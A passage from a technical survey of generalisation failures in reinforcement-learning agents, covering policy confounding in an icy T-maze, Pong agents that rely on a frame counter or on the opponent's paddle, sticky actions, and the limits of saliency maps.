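These methods cannot amplify levels that never occur. When no training level separated the cheese from the corner, the methods succeeded only if ACCEL's random changes could move the cheese. Poor estimates of regret also weaken them. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it had to estimate the best return from the agent's own attempts. The agent seldom achieved a high return by chance in the informative levels, so ACCEL underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

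Longer training does not fully make up for choosing levels poorly. When informative levels were very rare in the game with the dish, random sampling for 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million steps.

The dish experiment also shows how much the strength of a cue matters. In the main version, the network received the dish's position in six identical channels and the cheese's position in one. With a single channel for each, even random sampling was fairly robust, but the extra copies made it much more likely to produce an agent that pursued the dish. The regret-based methods performed about equally well in both versions.

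#### When the reward is unavailable in the new levels

Choosing levels by regret requires informative training levels with a correct reward. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without that reward. Their algorithm, ACE, compares images from the training levels with unlabelled images from levels where the coin has moved, and produces two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then chooses between them by looking at example images. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. An agent trained on the average of both functions, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. ACE is proprietary, and the paper gives few details of how it finds the two functions.

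Trinh and colleagues instead allowed a CoinRun agent to ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This consistently improved its performance, but when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made a mistake. This would be expected if the internal state does not represent the coin, because moving the coin would then leave that state unchanged and the new situation could not be detected from it.

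## An icy T-maze: a false cue created by the agent's own habits

In CoinRun and the coloured-door maze, researchers built the misleading correlation into the training levels. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023, revised 2024) show in *Bad Habits* that an agent can also create such a correlation itself by becoming good at its task. They call this effect policy confounding.

The main example is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the starting square, the agent sees a green or purple signal, and it has to reach the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. The agent sees its position at every step but the signal only at the start, so the network receives a stack of past observations as memory.

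A trained agent takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Once it is on a path, it can choose the right goal from its position alone and no longer needs to remember the signal.

In the test, a patch of ice in the middle of the maze makes the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one, or the reverse. An agent that chooses by position then heads for the wrong goal. Suau and colleagues call this a problem of "out-of-trajectory" generalisation, because the ice only pushes the agent onto a path that was also open to it in training. It is not strictly observational overfitting, since the ice changes the rules of the maze.

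### The agent learns the right rule and then loses it

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in the maze without ice and regularly tested them in the icy one, averaging the results over ten runs. The return rose in both mazes at first, but it began to fall in the icy maze once the agents had settled on particular paths. The paper shows this drop in learning curves but doesn't state its size. Reaching the wrong goal instead of the right one lowers the return by 2 points, so an agent that always chose by position would lose about that much per episode.

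To test whether the agents used the signal, the researchers swapped only its colour in the network's input and measured how much the action probabilities changed at each square. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had a strong influence at the top right square, next to the goals. By 100,000 steps this influence had disappeared, while the signal's influence at the starting square had grown. The agents had learned to check the signal before choosing a goal, and further training removed that behaviour.

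In this test the network received the past ten observations, and the shortest route takes eight steps. The signal was therefore still in the input when the agent reached the goal, so a lack of memory does not explain the loss.

### How a good policy creates the correlation

Suppose the two signals are equally common, and the agent takes its usual path for each signal with probability q and the other path otherwise. If it then chooses a goal by position, it is right with probability q, and its average reward at the goal is

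q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

An agent that remembers the signal always gets a reward of 1, so forgetting it lowers the average reward by 2(1 − q). This loss is 1 at q = 0.5, when the agent picks its path at random, 0.02 at q = 0.99, and zero at q = 1. The agent therefore removes its own incentive to use the signal as it settles into its routes.

The correlation exists only if the two routes stay separate. Other routes are just as short, and an agent whose routes overlapped would still need the signal on the shared section.

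Suau and colleagues suggest that the network forgets what it needed under earlier policies because the agent trains on nearly the same episodes again and again. The lack of an incentive to remember does not cause forgetting by itself. PPO is especially prone to this forgetting because it learns only from episodes that its current policy produces.

Trained agents can be very specialised to the situations they produce. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023), had agents take over simulated robots partway through another agent's episode. The new agents often failed from states where the original agents nearly always succeeded. Even agents trained with the same algorithm visited clearly separate sets of states.

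### Sufficient in every state, or only in the states a policy visits

The maze has four possible outcomes, of which a settled agent experiences only two:

| Signal | Goal reached | Reward at the goal | Occurs under the settled policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | +1 | Yes |
| Purple | Purple | +1 | Yes |
| Green | Purple | −1 | No |
| Purple | Green | −1 | No |

Predicting the reward in all four rows requires both the signal and the position. In the two rows that occur, the reward at either goal is always +1, so the position is enough. A representation that only has to work in the states the agent visits can leave out more, because it has fewer cases to distinguish.

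Suau and colleagues state this formally. Let s be the full state, including the agent's history, and let Φ(s) be the variables that a representation keeps. The representation is Markov if, for every state s, action a and possible next representation z,

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

P(z | s, a) = P(z | Φ(s), a)

Here R is the reward and P is a probability. The equations mean that adding the omitted variables would not improve predictions of the next reward or the next representation. A representation is π-Markov if the same equations hold for the states that a policy π visits and the actions it takes there, whether or not they hold elsewhere.

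In the maze, the smallest Markov representation consists of the signal and the position. Under the settled policy, the position alone is π-Markov from the second square onwards. Suau and colleagues prove that a π-Markov representation never needs more variables than a minimal Markov one and sometimes needs fewer. For an agent that always stands still, it needs none, because nothing ever changes.

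A fixed policy can also make a useless variable sufficient, which is how Suau and colleagues explain the Sonic agents' reliance on the timer.

The formal definition of policy confounding compares observing a situation with creating it. If the settled agent reaches the green goal by itself, the signal must have been green and the reward is +1. If someone places the agent at the green goal, the signal could have been either colour, and the reward could be +1 or −1. A representation is confounded by a policy when these two kinds of prediction differ:

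Rπ(Φ(s), a) ≠ Rπ(do(Φ(s)), a)

or when the corresponding predictions of the next representation differ. The term "do" means that someone sets the variables from outside, so that all states with those values count, including those the policy never visits. Whenever a π-Markov representation manages with fewer variables than a minimal Markov one, it is confounded in this sense.

The colour-swapping test does not settle whether the loss on the ice is recognition regret or decision regret, because it measured only the network's actions and the signal might still be present in the hidden layers. Even if the encoder passed on only the position after the start, the answer would depend on the test conditions, as with the clock encoder in the three-state example. If the ice always moved the agent across, a new head could take the lower path after a green signal and let the ice carry the agent to the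 upper one, so the loss would be decision regret. If the ice moved the agent only half the time, much of the loss would be recognition regret.

### A forgotten key and an ignored row

Suau and colleagues found the same pattern in two other small environments. In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key near the start of a corridor, then open a door at the far end. It sees only its position. In training it always starts at the same end as the key, so it always has the key by the time it approaches the door. In the test it starts close to the door without the key and has to go back for it.

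In Diversion, the agent crosses a grid of two rows and seven columns. It sees eight numbers, seven for its column and one for its row. The best route stays in the top row, so the agent can learn to ignore the row. The test then blocks the usual route and forces the agent into the bottom row. The current observation contains everything the agent needs, so policy confounding can occur even in a task that requires no memory.

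PPO's test return rose and then fell in both environments. DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience, still performed optimally in the training and test versions of all three environments long after it had found the best policy.

### Keeping older experience and adding random actions

DQN's advantage came from its replay buffer, which stores the past experience it learns from. The buffer held 100,000 steps, enough to keep episodes from many earlier policies, including some in which the agent had strayed onto the "wrong" path. When Suau and colleagues reduced the buffer to 10,000 steps, recent episodes filled it and performance in the icy maze fell.

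More exploration made up for the smaller buffer. In the original set-up, DQN's rate of random actions fell from 100% to zero over the first 20,000 steps. When the final rate was 10% instead, the agent could cope with the ice. For PPO, the researchers replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones, and its performance in the icy maze no longer declined. Random actions also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

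A later calculation in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) suggests why Key2Door is harder. It uses a version with two actions, left and right, in which the agent can see whether it has the key. An agent that moves at random has the key on 83.2% of its visits to the square where the test starts. If it takes the better action 90% of the time, this rises to 99.9%. A perfect agent with 20% of its choices replaced by random ones also takes the better action 90% of the time, because half of the random choices are right. Random mistakes therefore almost never bring the agent to the door without the key.

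#### Giving rare experiences more weight

Suau also tested a remedy that changes how much the agent learns from rare experiences. PPO normally updates its policy using the advantage, the difference between the return after an action and the value head's prediction. For a value head that sees only a representation Φ(s), Suau proves that

advantage = (1 − p) × (Q − Q′)

Here p is the probability of this exact state-action pair among all those with the same representation. Q is the pair's expected return, and Q′ is the average expected return of the other pairs. The factor 1 − p reduces the weight of common experiences compared with rare ones.

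With the 90% policy and a value head that receives only position, moving right towards the door has an advantage of 0.006 when the agent has the key and −0.994 when it doesn't. The raw expected returns are 1 and 0, so an agent trained on these returns would learn mostly from the common case. In all three environments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in training and testing, whereas those trained on raw expected returns did poorly in testing. Each result is an average over ten runs.

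PPO had failed in the earlier experiments even though it uses advantages. Suau's explanation is that most implementations rescale the advantages in every batch, which removes the effect. In Key2Door, agents with this rescaling did fail the test. Larger batches helped agents trained on raw returns in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in the icy maze. Weighting can help only if the rare experiences occur. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments.

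### From positions and signals to images

In all three environments, the agents receive positions and signals as short lists of numbers rather than camera images, so the experiments do not show how often policy confounding occurs in image-based agents. But the mechanism does not depend on the form of the input. It requires only a policy that visits few of the possible states and a network that can ignore some of its inputs. An image often includes more by-products of the agent's past actions, such as how far the scenery has moved, than a list of coordinates does.

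*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with very small colour images. The agent starts at one end of a cross and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training versions has its own starting point and background colour. If the agent always goes straight to the centre, each colour appears with only one action. The agent can reach the other arms in every version, and if it visits them too, each colour appears with all four actions.

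This correlation comes partly from the colours and starting points the researchers chose, but it holds only while the agent keeps to its best routes. Over 100 runs, PPO mastered the training versions but did not reliably reach the centre on a white background. The Explore-Go method did significantly better. It begins each training episode with a random number of steps in which the agent explores and ignores the reward. The agent then practises the task from wherever it ends up, and learns only from this second part.

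Explore-Go also helped in ViZDoom, a maze game with first-person images. The goal could be in four places during training and 14 in testing. Agents with and without Explore-Go did about equally well in training, but those with it did significantly better in testing. In a simulated task of turning an object with a robot finger, Explore-Go clearly helped an agent that learned from images, but its benefit was slight and uncertain for one that received the simulator's state.

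These tests are harder than the icy maze because the agent faces goals or backgrounds it could not have encountered in training, however much it explored. In these tests, wider exploration can help only indirectly, by making irrelevant features less reliable as cues.

#### How much wider experience helps

*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that PPO with Explore-Go averaged 0.92 in training and 0.74 on new mazes over 20 runs in Four Rooms, a Minigrid maze. A gap of 0.18 therefore remained despite Explore-Go's wider exploration.

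They also isolated the effect of varied experience by training new networks to copy an existing agent that controls a robot arm. Copies trained only on the agent's usual episodes scored 1.20 in training and 0.39 in testing. Adding episodes from random starting poses changed these scores to 1.14 and 0.49, which reduced the gap by about a fifth, from 0.81 to 0.65. Both sets of copies learned from the same agent, so the improvement came from the additional situations.

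Meng Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, also links generalisation to experience away from the best routes. In a visual navigation task, PPO agents succeeded more often in new situations than agents that imitated optimal routes, even when the imitators had extra optimal examples. Song attributes this to PPO's ability to combine fragments of past attempts, most of them failures. The two kinds of agent also differ in how they learn, so the comparison does not show that the failed attempts caused the higher success rate.

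More exploration does not always improve generalisation. In Four Rooms, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues compared Explore-Go with a version of DQN that explored throughout training. That version visited more of the possible situations but predicted future reward less accurately and did worse on new mazes. Adding Explore-Go's exploratory steps to the training data also made generalisation worse. An agent that reaches an unusual situation and keeps exploring learns little about how to succeed from there, whereas Explore-Go makes the agent attempt the task from that point.

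## Pong with a frame counter and decorative images

An agent that always follows the same routine can use a timer to choose its actions, as in Sonic the Hedgehog. Hüyük and colleagues built a version of Pong where this can happen and measured how much of the resulting generalisation failure comes from the encoder and how much from the decision head.

### The modified game

The researchers switched off sticky actions to make the game deterministic and ended each game at the first point. They also added a frame counter, a white progress bar that grows along the top of the picture with every frame.

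They also attached a second picture of the same size, filled with an abstract pattern that depends on the ball's horizontal and vertical position and the height of each paddle. A network with fixed random weights turns these four numbers into the image, much as in the artificial images of Song and colleagues. The researchers chose the weights so that no information is lost. Training uses two such networks, and each game uses one at random, just as different levels of a game may have different scenery.

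The counter is a spurious feature, like the clock in the three-state example. Each length of the bar goes with one correct move only because every training game starts from the same state and the agent repeats its moves.

The decorations are irrelevant because they only repeat what the game field already shows. The best move for a given position of the ball and paddles is the same whatever the pattern looks like. The two descriptions overlap here, as they do for the poster in the corridor, because an agent that can see the ball doesn't need the counter either, and in training the patterns accompany the right moves as reliably as the counter does.

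### A delayed start and a new set of patterns

In the first test, the game runs for between 1 and 21 steps with no input before the agent takes over, and the counter does not count these steps. After a delay of ten steps, the game is in the same state that an agent would have reached in training by standing still for ten steps, but the bar is empty instead of showing ten frames. The test changes the starting state, so it falls outside the strict definition of observational overfitting, but the main novelty for the agent is the mismatch between the bar and the ball.

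In the second test, the game starts as usual and the counter is correct, but the patterns come from two new networks. Only the appearance changes, so this test does fit the strict definition.

As in the coloured-door maze, the researchers used fixed filters to control what each agent could see. They trained all the agents with PPO and repeated everything five times. Training regret was 0.023 or less for every agent. The table gives the generalisation regret, with the recognition and decision parts in brackets in that order:

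| Agent | Delayed start | Verdict | New decorations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full screen | 0.655 (0.003, 0.652) | over-specific | 0.699 (0.002, 0.696) | over-specific |
| Counter hidden | 0.001 (0.000, 0.001) | generalises | 0.642 (0.001, 0.641) | over-specific |
| Game field only | 0.001 (0.001, 0.000) | generalises | 0.006 (0.001, 0.005) | generalises |
| Counter only | 0.954 (0.737, 0.217) | under-specific | 0.023 (0.002, 0.021) | generalises |

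Hüyük and colleagues give no verdict for the full-screen agent, but its results fit their definition of over-specific in both tests.

Two of the successes follow from the design, because the agents that see only the game field or only the counter never see the decorations. Their regrets of 0.006 and 0.023 are the same as in training. The counter-hidden agent's success after a delayed start is more informative, because it had trained from a single starting state but played almost perfectly from 21 others.

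### Why the full-screen agent fails both tests

After a delayed start, the full-screen agent loses 0.655, while the agent with the counter hidden loses almost nothing. The counter is the only difference between them, so it must cause the loss.

But the full-screen agent cannot be relying on the counter alone, because new decorations hurt its performance even though the counter is still correct in that test. It cannot be relying on the decorations alone either, because a delayed start also hurts its performance even though the decorations still follow the ball. In each test, two of the three sources of information (game field, counter and decorations) remain correct, yet the agent loses about two-thirds of the achievable return. The decision head evidently combines the sources in a way that fails when any one of them is wrong, much as the robot in the corridor turned by the wrong amount when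 only the poster was missing.

The two kinds of regret separate much more clearly in Pong than in the maze. After a delayed start, the full-screen agent's recognition regret is 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the encoder kept the information needed to play in every run. In the maze, the standard deviation of the unfiltered agent's recognition regret across runs was larger than its mean, possibly because a grey door gave the encoder a colour code it had never received, whereas a delayed start in Pong only recombines familiar pictures.

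The size of the loss was less consistent. With new decorations, the full-screen agent's regret had a standard deviation of 0.353. Since regret cannot exceed 1, at least one of the five agents must have had a regret below 0.4.

### The same counter, two kinds of error

After a delayed start, a new decision head recovers 0.652 of the 0.655 that the full-screen agent loses. The encoder had kept information about the ball and the paddles, but the old head used it badly. For the counter-only agent, a new head recovers 0.217 of 0.954. The same counter therefore causes a decision error when the encoder also keeps the ball, and a representation error when the encoder has only the counter to use.

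Each game has a single point and regret is scaled to be at most 1, so regret is roughly the share of games lost. By this measure, the old counter-only agent wins about 5% of its games, equivalent to winning at one of the 21 possible delays. The best new head wins about 26%, equivalent to winning at five or six. A new head cannot do much better, because it has to act the same way for each length of the bar, whatever the delay was. If the delay were always ten steps, a new head could learn one new sequence of moves, and the loss would be decision regret, as with the clock in the three-state example.

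The two errors need different fixes. Over-specific representations need a method that discourages reliance on irrelevant features, such as that of Sonar and colleagues. For under-specific ones, Hüyük and colleagues suggest extra objectives that train the encoder to extract the critical features. In Pong, such an objective might be to predict the ball's position.

The full-screen agent's dependence on the counter should be easy to remove. Random delays during training would make the counter unreliable, so a head trained with them would have to use the ball. The agent's dependence on the decorations is harder to remove, because a head retrained on two new patterns may come to depend on those instead. More variety would help, as additional training levels do in the linear model of Song and colleagues.

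An extra objective would not help the counter-only agent, because its filter removes the ball from the input. It would help only an agent whose input includes the ball but whose encoder leaves it out. This experiment produced no such agent, because the encoder kept the ball whenever it was visible. The Pong results therefore show how an under-specific representation affects an agent, but not that ordinary training on a full screen would produce such a representation. The narrow encoders in the coloured-door maze are better evidence for that.

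### How far the result applies to ordinary Atari games

This experiment is deterministic, as is normal for Atari games without sticky actions. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that memorisation is to be expected in simulators whose only randomness comes from an initial seed.

Some ordinary games also have on-screen clocks. Private Eye, for example, has a countdown timer. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) cites this timer to explain why a new agent that took over partway through the game scored slightly worse.

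Ending the game at the first point makes memorisation much easier than in a full game, which goes to 21 points. In a deterministic game, after one wrong move, the rest of the memorised moves may no longer fit the game. The counter-only agent loses about 2.3% of its one-point games even in training. If each point in a full game carried the same risk, the agent would win 21 points in a row only about 61% of the time. The bar is also too short for a full game, since it is completely white after 164 frames at most.

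Even so, memorised sequences can score well in full-length games. Machado and colleagues describe the Brute, an algorithm built to exploit determinism. It records every sequence of actions it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 Atari games.

But the Brute is a search algorithm, so its success does not show that a network trained on images would also memorise. Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone tested networks that an evolutionary algorithm had produced for 61 Atari games, in an experiment that Machado and colleagues reproduce. Networks evolved in the deterministic games did significantly worse when the researchers added mild randomness. Those evolved with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but were more robust.

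### Random starts

Researchers use two standard methods to discourage memorised sequences. The older one starts each game with a random number of "no-ops" (usually up to 30), steps on which the agent does nothing. Enemies and other objects move meanwhile, so the agent takes over in a slightly different situation each time. The delayed start in the Pong experiment is a test of this kind, except that the researchers held the counter back.

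That exception matters because a clock that belongs to the game would keep running during the no-ops. In Pong it would still match the ball's position until the agent's moves affected the ball, so an agent that relied on it might do much better than the counter-only agent did. No-ops probably guard less well against an agent relying on a clock than against one blindly playing a sequence of moves from its first turn.

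Machado and colleagues also criticise no-ops because they have no effect in the game Freeway and leave play deterministic after the start, so methods like the Brute still perform well.

A more demanding version starts the agent from positions taken from a person's game. On a scale where random play scores 0% and an average person scores 100%, *Observe and Look Further* (2018) reports that Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, has a median score of 231% with no-op starts and at most 159% with human starts. Memorisation may explain some of this drop, but so may the starting positions. As Machado and colleagues note, an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer score 21 points.

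### Sticky actions

Sticky actions add randomness throughout the game by repeating the previous action with probability ς (sigma), normally 0.25. A new action therefore takes effect exactly k frames late with probability ςᵏ(1 − ς). (Machado and colleagues print this formula with ς and 1 − ς swapped.) When ς is 0.25, 75% of new actions take effect on time, 19% are one frame late and 5% are two frames late.

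These delays are small, but they accumulate. A memorised sequence with ten changes of action runs exactly on time with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, and one with twenty changes with probability 0.3%. An agent can correct for a late move only if it watches the screen instead of following a clock. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, 0.25 is the highest value at which human testers noticed no lag in the controls.

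The agent can also cancel an action that is still repeating, which would be impossible if every action were only delayed. In Q\*bert, where jumping off the pyramid loses a life, the agent will probably be safe if it stops pressing the joystick before it lands on the edge.

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN, which learns from the screen, in five games with and without sticky actions:

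| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score, while DQN's score changed by at most 11%. *Dopamine* (2018) found that sticky actions usually lower the scores of DQN and Rainbow somewhat, but that both still learn and Rainbow continues to outperform DQN.

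The comparison does not show whether DQN exploits determinism, because the DQN agents in the sticky games had also trained with sticky actions. DQN can learn to play without determinism, but it may still rely on it when it is available. Testing that would require training an agent in the deterministic game and then switching on sticky actions, with no further learning.

Many researchers still train without sticky actions. The Farama Foundation maintains two current versions of each Atari game, one with sticky actions at 25% and one with none, which it describes as the most popular. Its *ALE Vector Environment Guide* describes a faster interface that uses up to 30 no-ops and no sticky actions by default. EnvPool, another fast simulator, also leaves sticky actions off by default.

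Sticky actions and random starts do not prevent every kind of overfitting. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on randomly generated mazes. According to Cobbe and colleagues' summary, the agents could memorise many training mazes, and the two methods often failed to stop them. Both methods vary what happens within a level but not the level itself, so a cue that identifies the level remains reliable. The decorations in the Pong experiment would be just as reliable with sticky actions, because they are computed from the actual positions of the ball and paddles. Any regularity in the game's own behaviour, including the computer opponent's movements, would also remain reliable.

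## Pong: an agent that watches the opponent's paddle

Sticky actions disrupt a memorised routine but don't change how the computer opponent behaves. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents trained with sticky actions in ordinary Pong exploit a pattern in this behaviour. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay, so an agent can learn to position its own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This cue is part of the ordinary game, and the agents that relied on it outscored the usual human benchmark.

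### How closely the opponent follows the ball

Delfosse and colleagues had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between the two heights was 0.996, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The rank correlations were 0.995 (Spearman) and 0.964 (Kendall).

A rough calculation shows how useful this is to an agent. A paddle is 16 pixels high and can move over a range of 156 pixels. If the ball spends equal time at every height in that range, the standard deviation of its height is 156/√12, or about 45 pixels. Predicting the ball's height from the opponent's paddle then leaves a typical error of

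45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels

A paddle centred on the predicted height extends 8 pixels in each direction, so it would usually hit the ball.

The correlation may be weaker in skilled play, because the agent wins points with shots the opponent fails to reach. But the ball is moving away from the agent during those shots, so the cue fails mainly when the agent does not need it to defend. Training therefore does little to reduce the agent's reliance on it.

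### Hiding the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues tested whether agents depended on the cue by making the opponent invisible without changing how it played. Because only the image changes, this test fits the strict definition of observational overfitting.

Scores in a full game run from −21 to 21. PPO agents that learned from images averaged 16.4 ± 1.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 14.6 for the human benchmark. When the opponent was hidden, the agents could not return the ball, even though it was still in full view, and their scores fell to about the level of random play (−20.7). A DQN agent failed in the same way.

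A screen with only one paddle is also unlike anything in training, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar picture. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025), image-based PPO agents also lost, though less heavily, to an opponent that stayed visible but stood still part of the time. The paper also cites earlier tests in which image-based agents trained on such altered games did as well as in the ordinary game. The altered games are therefore no harder to learn, so the loss is a failure to generalise.

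### Why saliency maps did not reveal the shortcut

Saliency maps of DQN agents playing Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, a pattern that at least two strategies could produce. A good player might use the ball to decide where to place its paddle and the opponent's position to decide where to aim. An agent might instead match the position of the opponent's paddle and use the ball only for timing.

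The way these maps are made explains the ambiguity. The method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* blurs a small region of the image and measures how much the network's output changes:

saliency of a region = ½ × (sum of squared changes in the action scores)

The network converts the action scores into action probabilities. Repeating the calculation across the image gives the map. A high value means that the output is sensitive to blurring at that location, but it does not show which action became more likely or what the network used the region for.

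The maps that exposed reliance on "hint pixels" also helped non-experts notice it. Of 31 students who watched videos of two Breakout agents, 35.5% judged the agent without useful hints to be more robust, and 58.1% did so after seeing the maps. Any sensitivity to hint pixels is suspicious because they have no proper use in the game. Sensitivity to the opponent's paddle does not by itself prove that an agent relies on a spurious feature, since the paddle has a legitimate use in play.

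The same researchers had also examined a Pong agent that beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and little else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism and had overfitted to this particular opponent. That conclusion resembles the later finding, but the maps did not show that the opponent's paddle was the cue. The maps could also miss anything the agent remembered from earlier frames, because the method blurred only the latest frame.

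The maps in Delfosse and colleagues' paper provide some evidence about the encoder. If blurring or altering the ball changes the output, the encoder must pass on some information about the ball. At least part of the loss when the opponent is hidden may therefore be decision regret, but measuring how much would require retraining the head on a frozen encoder.

### Testing the explanations that maps suggest

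*Exploratory Not Explanatory* surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps and found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

The researchers then tested several explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a "tunnel" through the wall. The maps highlight such a tunnel, but the highlighting changed or faded when the researchers moved the tunnel sideways or mirrored the scene, so it depended on the tunnel's location. This test compares only the maps and does not measure whether the agent still sends the ball into the relocated tunnel.

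Their experiment with Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, also measured the agent's rewards. The displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own figure. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, but the score stayed about as salient as before. The correlation between the changes in reward and saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27, so similar saliency maps could accompany small or large losses of reward.

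Later work found that the maps also depend on how researchers alter the pixels. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods on DQN agents in four games. They started with a fully obscured image, uncovered the pixels each map ranked most important first, and recorded how quickly the agent's estimate of future reward recovered. In Pac-Man, a method that covers patches in black scored 3.08 when the obscured pixels were black, against 0.53 for a random map. When the obscured pixels were random noise, the method scored 0.54 and the random map 0.85. No method did well in every version of the test.

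Huber and colleagues also replaced the agents' learned weights with random ones, which should change a faithful map completely. The blurring method's maps changed little when only the output layer was randomised, although that layer most directly affects the choice of action. Measuring the change in the chosen action alone, instead of in all actions, largely fixed this.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added up the saliency on each object and compared agents trained with different algorithms. In Breakout, about 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks for DQN and a related algorithm, compared with about 20% for PPO and another actor-critic method. Recolouring the bricks severely harmed the performance of the first two but barely affected the others. Changes to the score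 display and the wall, which had little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of them.

The maps had correctly indicated which agents would be fragile, but only the recolouring confirmed this. Beylier and colleagues state that such profiles cannot establish whether the policy uses a feature. In Pong, a large share of saliency on the opponent's paddle would have been a good reason to try hiding the paddle.

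### Deleting the opponent from a list of objects

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut with a different kind of agent, whose decisions a person can read. It uses concept bottlenecks, which are stages where all the information passed on consists of named quantities. The agent works in three steps:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour.
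2. A set of fixed formulas calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small network chooses an action from these numbers. After training it with PPO, the researchers convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests such as whether a distance exceeds 15 pixels.

In Pong, one branch of the tree based its action on the vertical distance between the two paddles. This gave the researchers a precise hypothesis, which the saliency maps had not. They examined the opponent's movements, then tested the hypothesis by hiding the opponent.

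The concept-based agent also learned the shortcut, even though its concepts are readable. It averaged 17.2 ± 1.9 in the ordinary game and, like the image-based agents, fell to about random level when the opponent was hidden. This agent receives the positions of the paddle and the ball as numbers, so the paddle's much larger size, which might make it easier for a convolutional network to detect, does not explain the agent's failure. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle is a more reliable cue because the ball sometimes flickers on the screen.

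Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent fixes the problem. The new agent averaged 17.5 ± 1.8 in the ordinary game and could also play when the opponent was hidden. The second result follows from the design, because hiding an object cannot affect an agent that never receives it as input. The score in the ordinary game is more informative, since it shows that an agent can beat this opponent without being given its position. The researchers removed several other properties and relations at the same time, so the small rise from 17.2 to 17.5 is not evidence that deleting the opponent improves play.

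This repair requires someone who knows which object to remove, and it would harm the agent in a game where it needs that object. It also does not address the problem of learning from images, because the experiments used an existing tool to supply the objects. For an image-based agent, the equivalent would be to paint over the opponent's paddle during training.

Delfosse and colleagues also tried an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. An untrained agent then made a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230, and agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. This is somewhat surprising because an agent that followed the opponent's paddle would also collect most of the extra reward.

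### Masking the background but keeping the objects as pixels

Blüml and colleagues question whether an agent needs a list of named objects to avoid the shortcut. Their method, OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking), finds a box around each object and blanks out everything else. An ordinary convolutional network then learns from the masked image. They tried four versions:

- Object masks keep the original pixels inside each box.
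- Binary masks fill every box with the same value.
- Class masks give each type of object its own value.
- Planes put each type of object in a separate image.

With all four, PPO agents scored the maximum of 21 both in ordinary Pong and with the opponent hidden. An agent that received a list of object properties also scored 21 in the ordinary game, but −20.88 with the opponent hidden. These figures come from three training runs per method, with ten games each. The researchers switched off sticky actions for testing, so the games may have varied little.

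The results show that a symbolic list is neither necessary nor sufficient for playing against a hidden opponent. The masked agents succeeded without one, while the agent with the full list failed until a person deleted the opponent from it in Delfosse and colleagues' version. But a list also lets a person see what the agent relies on, which masking does not.

The reason masking worked is also unclear, because the opponent's paddle was visible throughout training and followed the ball as closely as ever. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the masks, together with a convolutional network's tendency to rely on nearby features, lead the agent to use the ball, which bounces off the agent's own paddle. However, a network trained on unmasked images has the same tendency, and Pong has very little background to remove. The paper also gives no hidden-opponent score for PPO agents trained on unmasked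 images with the same settings, which would show how much of the success is due to the masks. The best available comparison is the test with an opponent that sometimes stands still. The masked agents did better in it than the unmasked one but often lost points.

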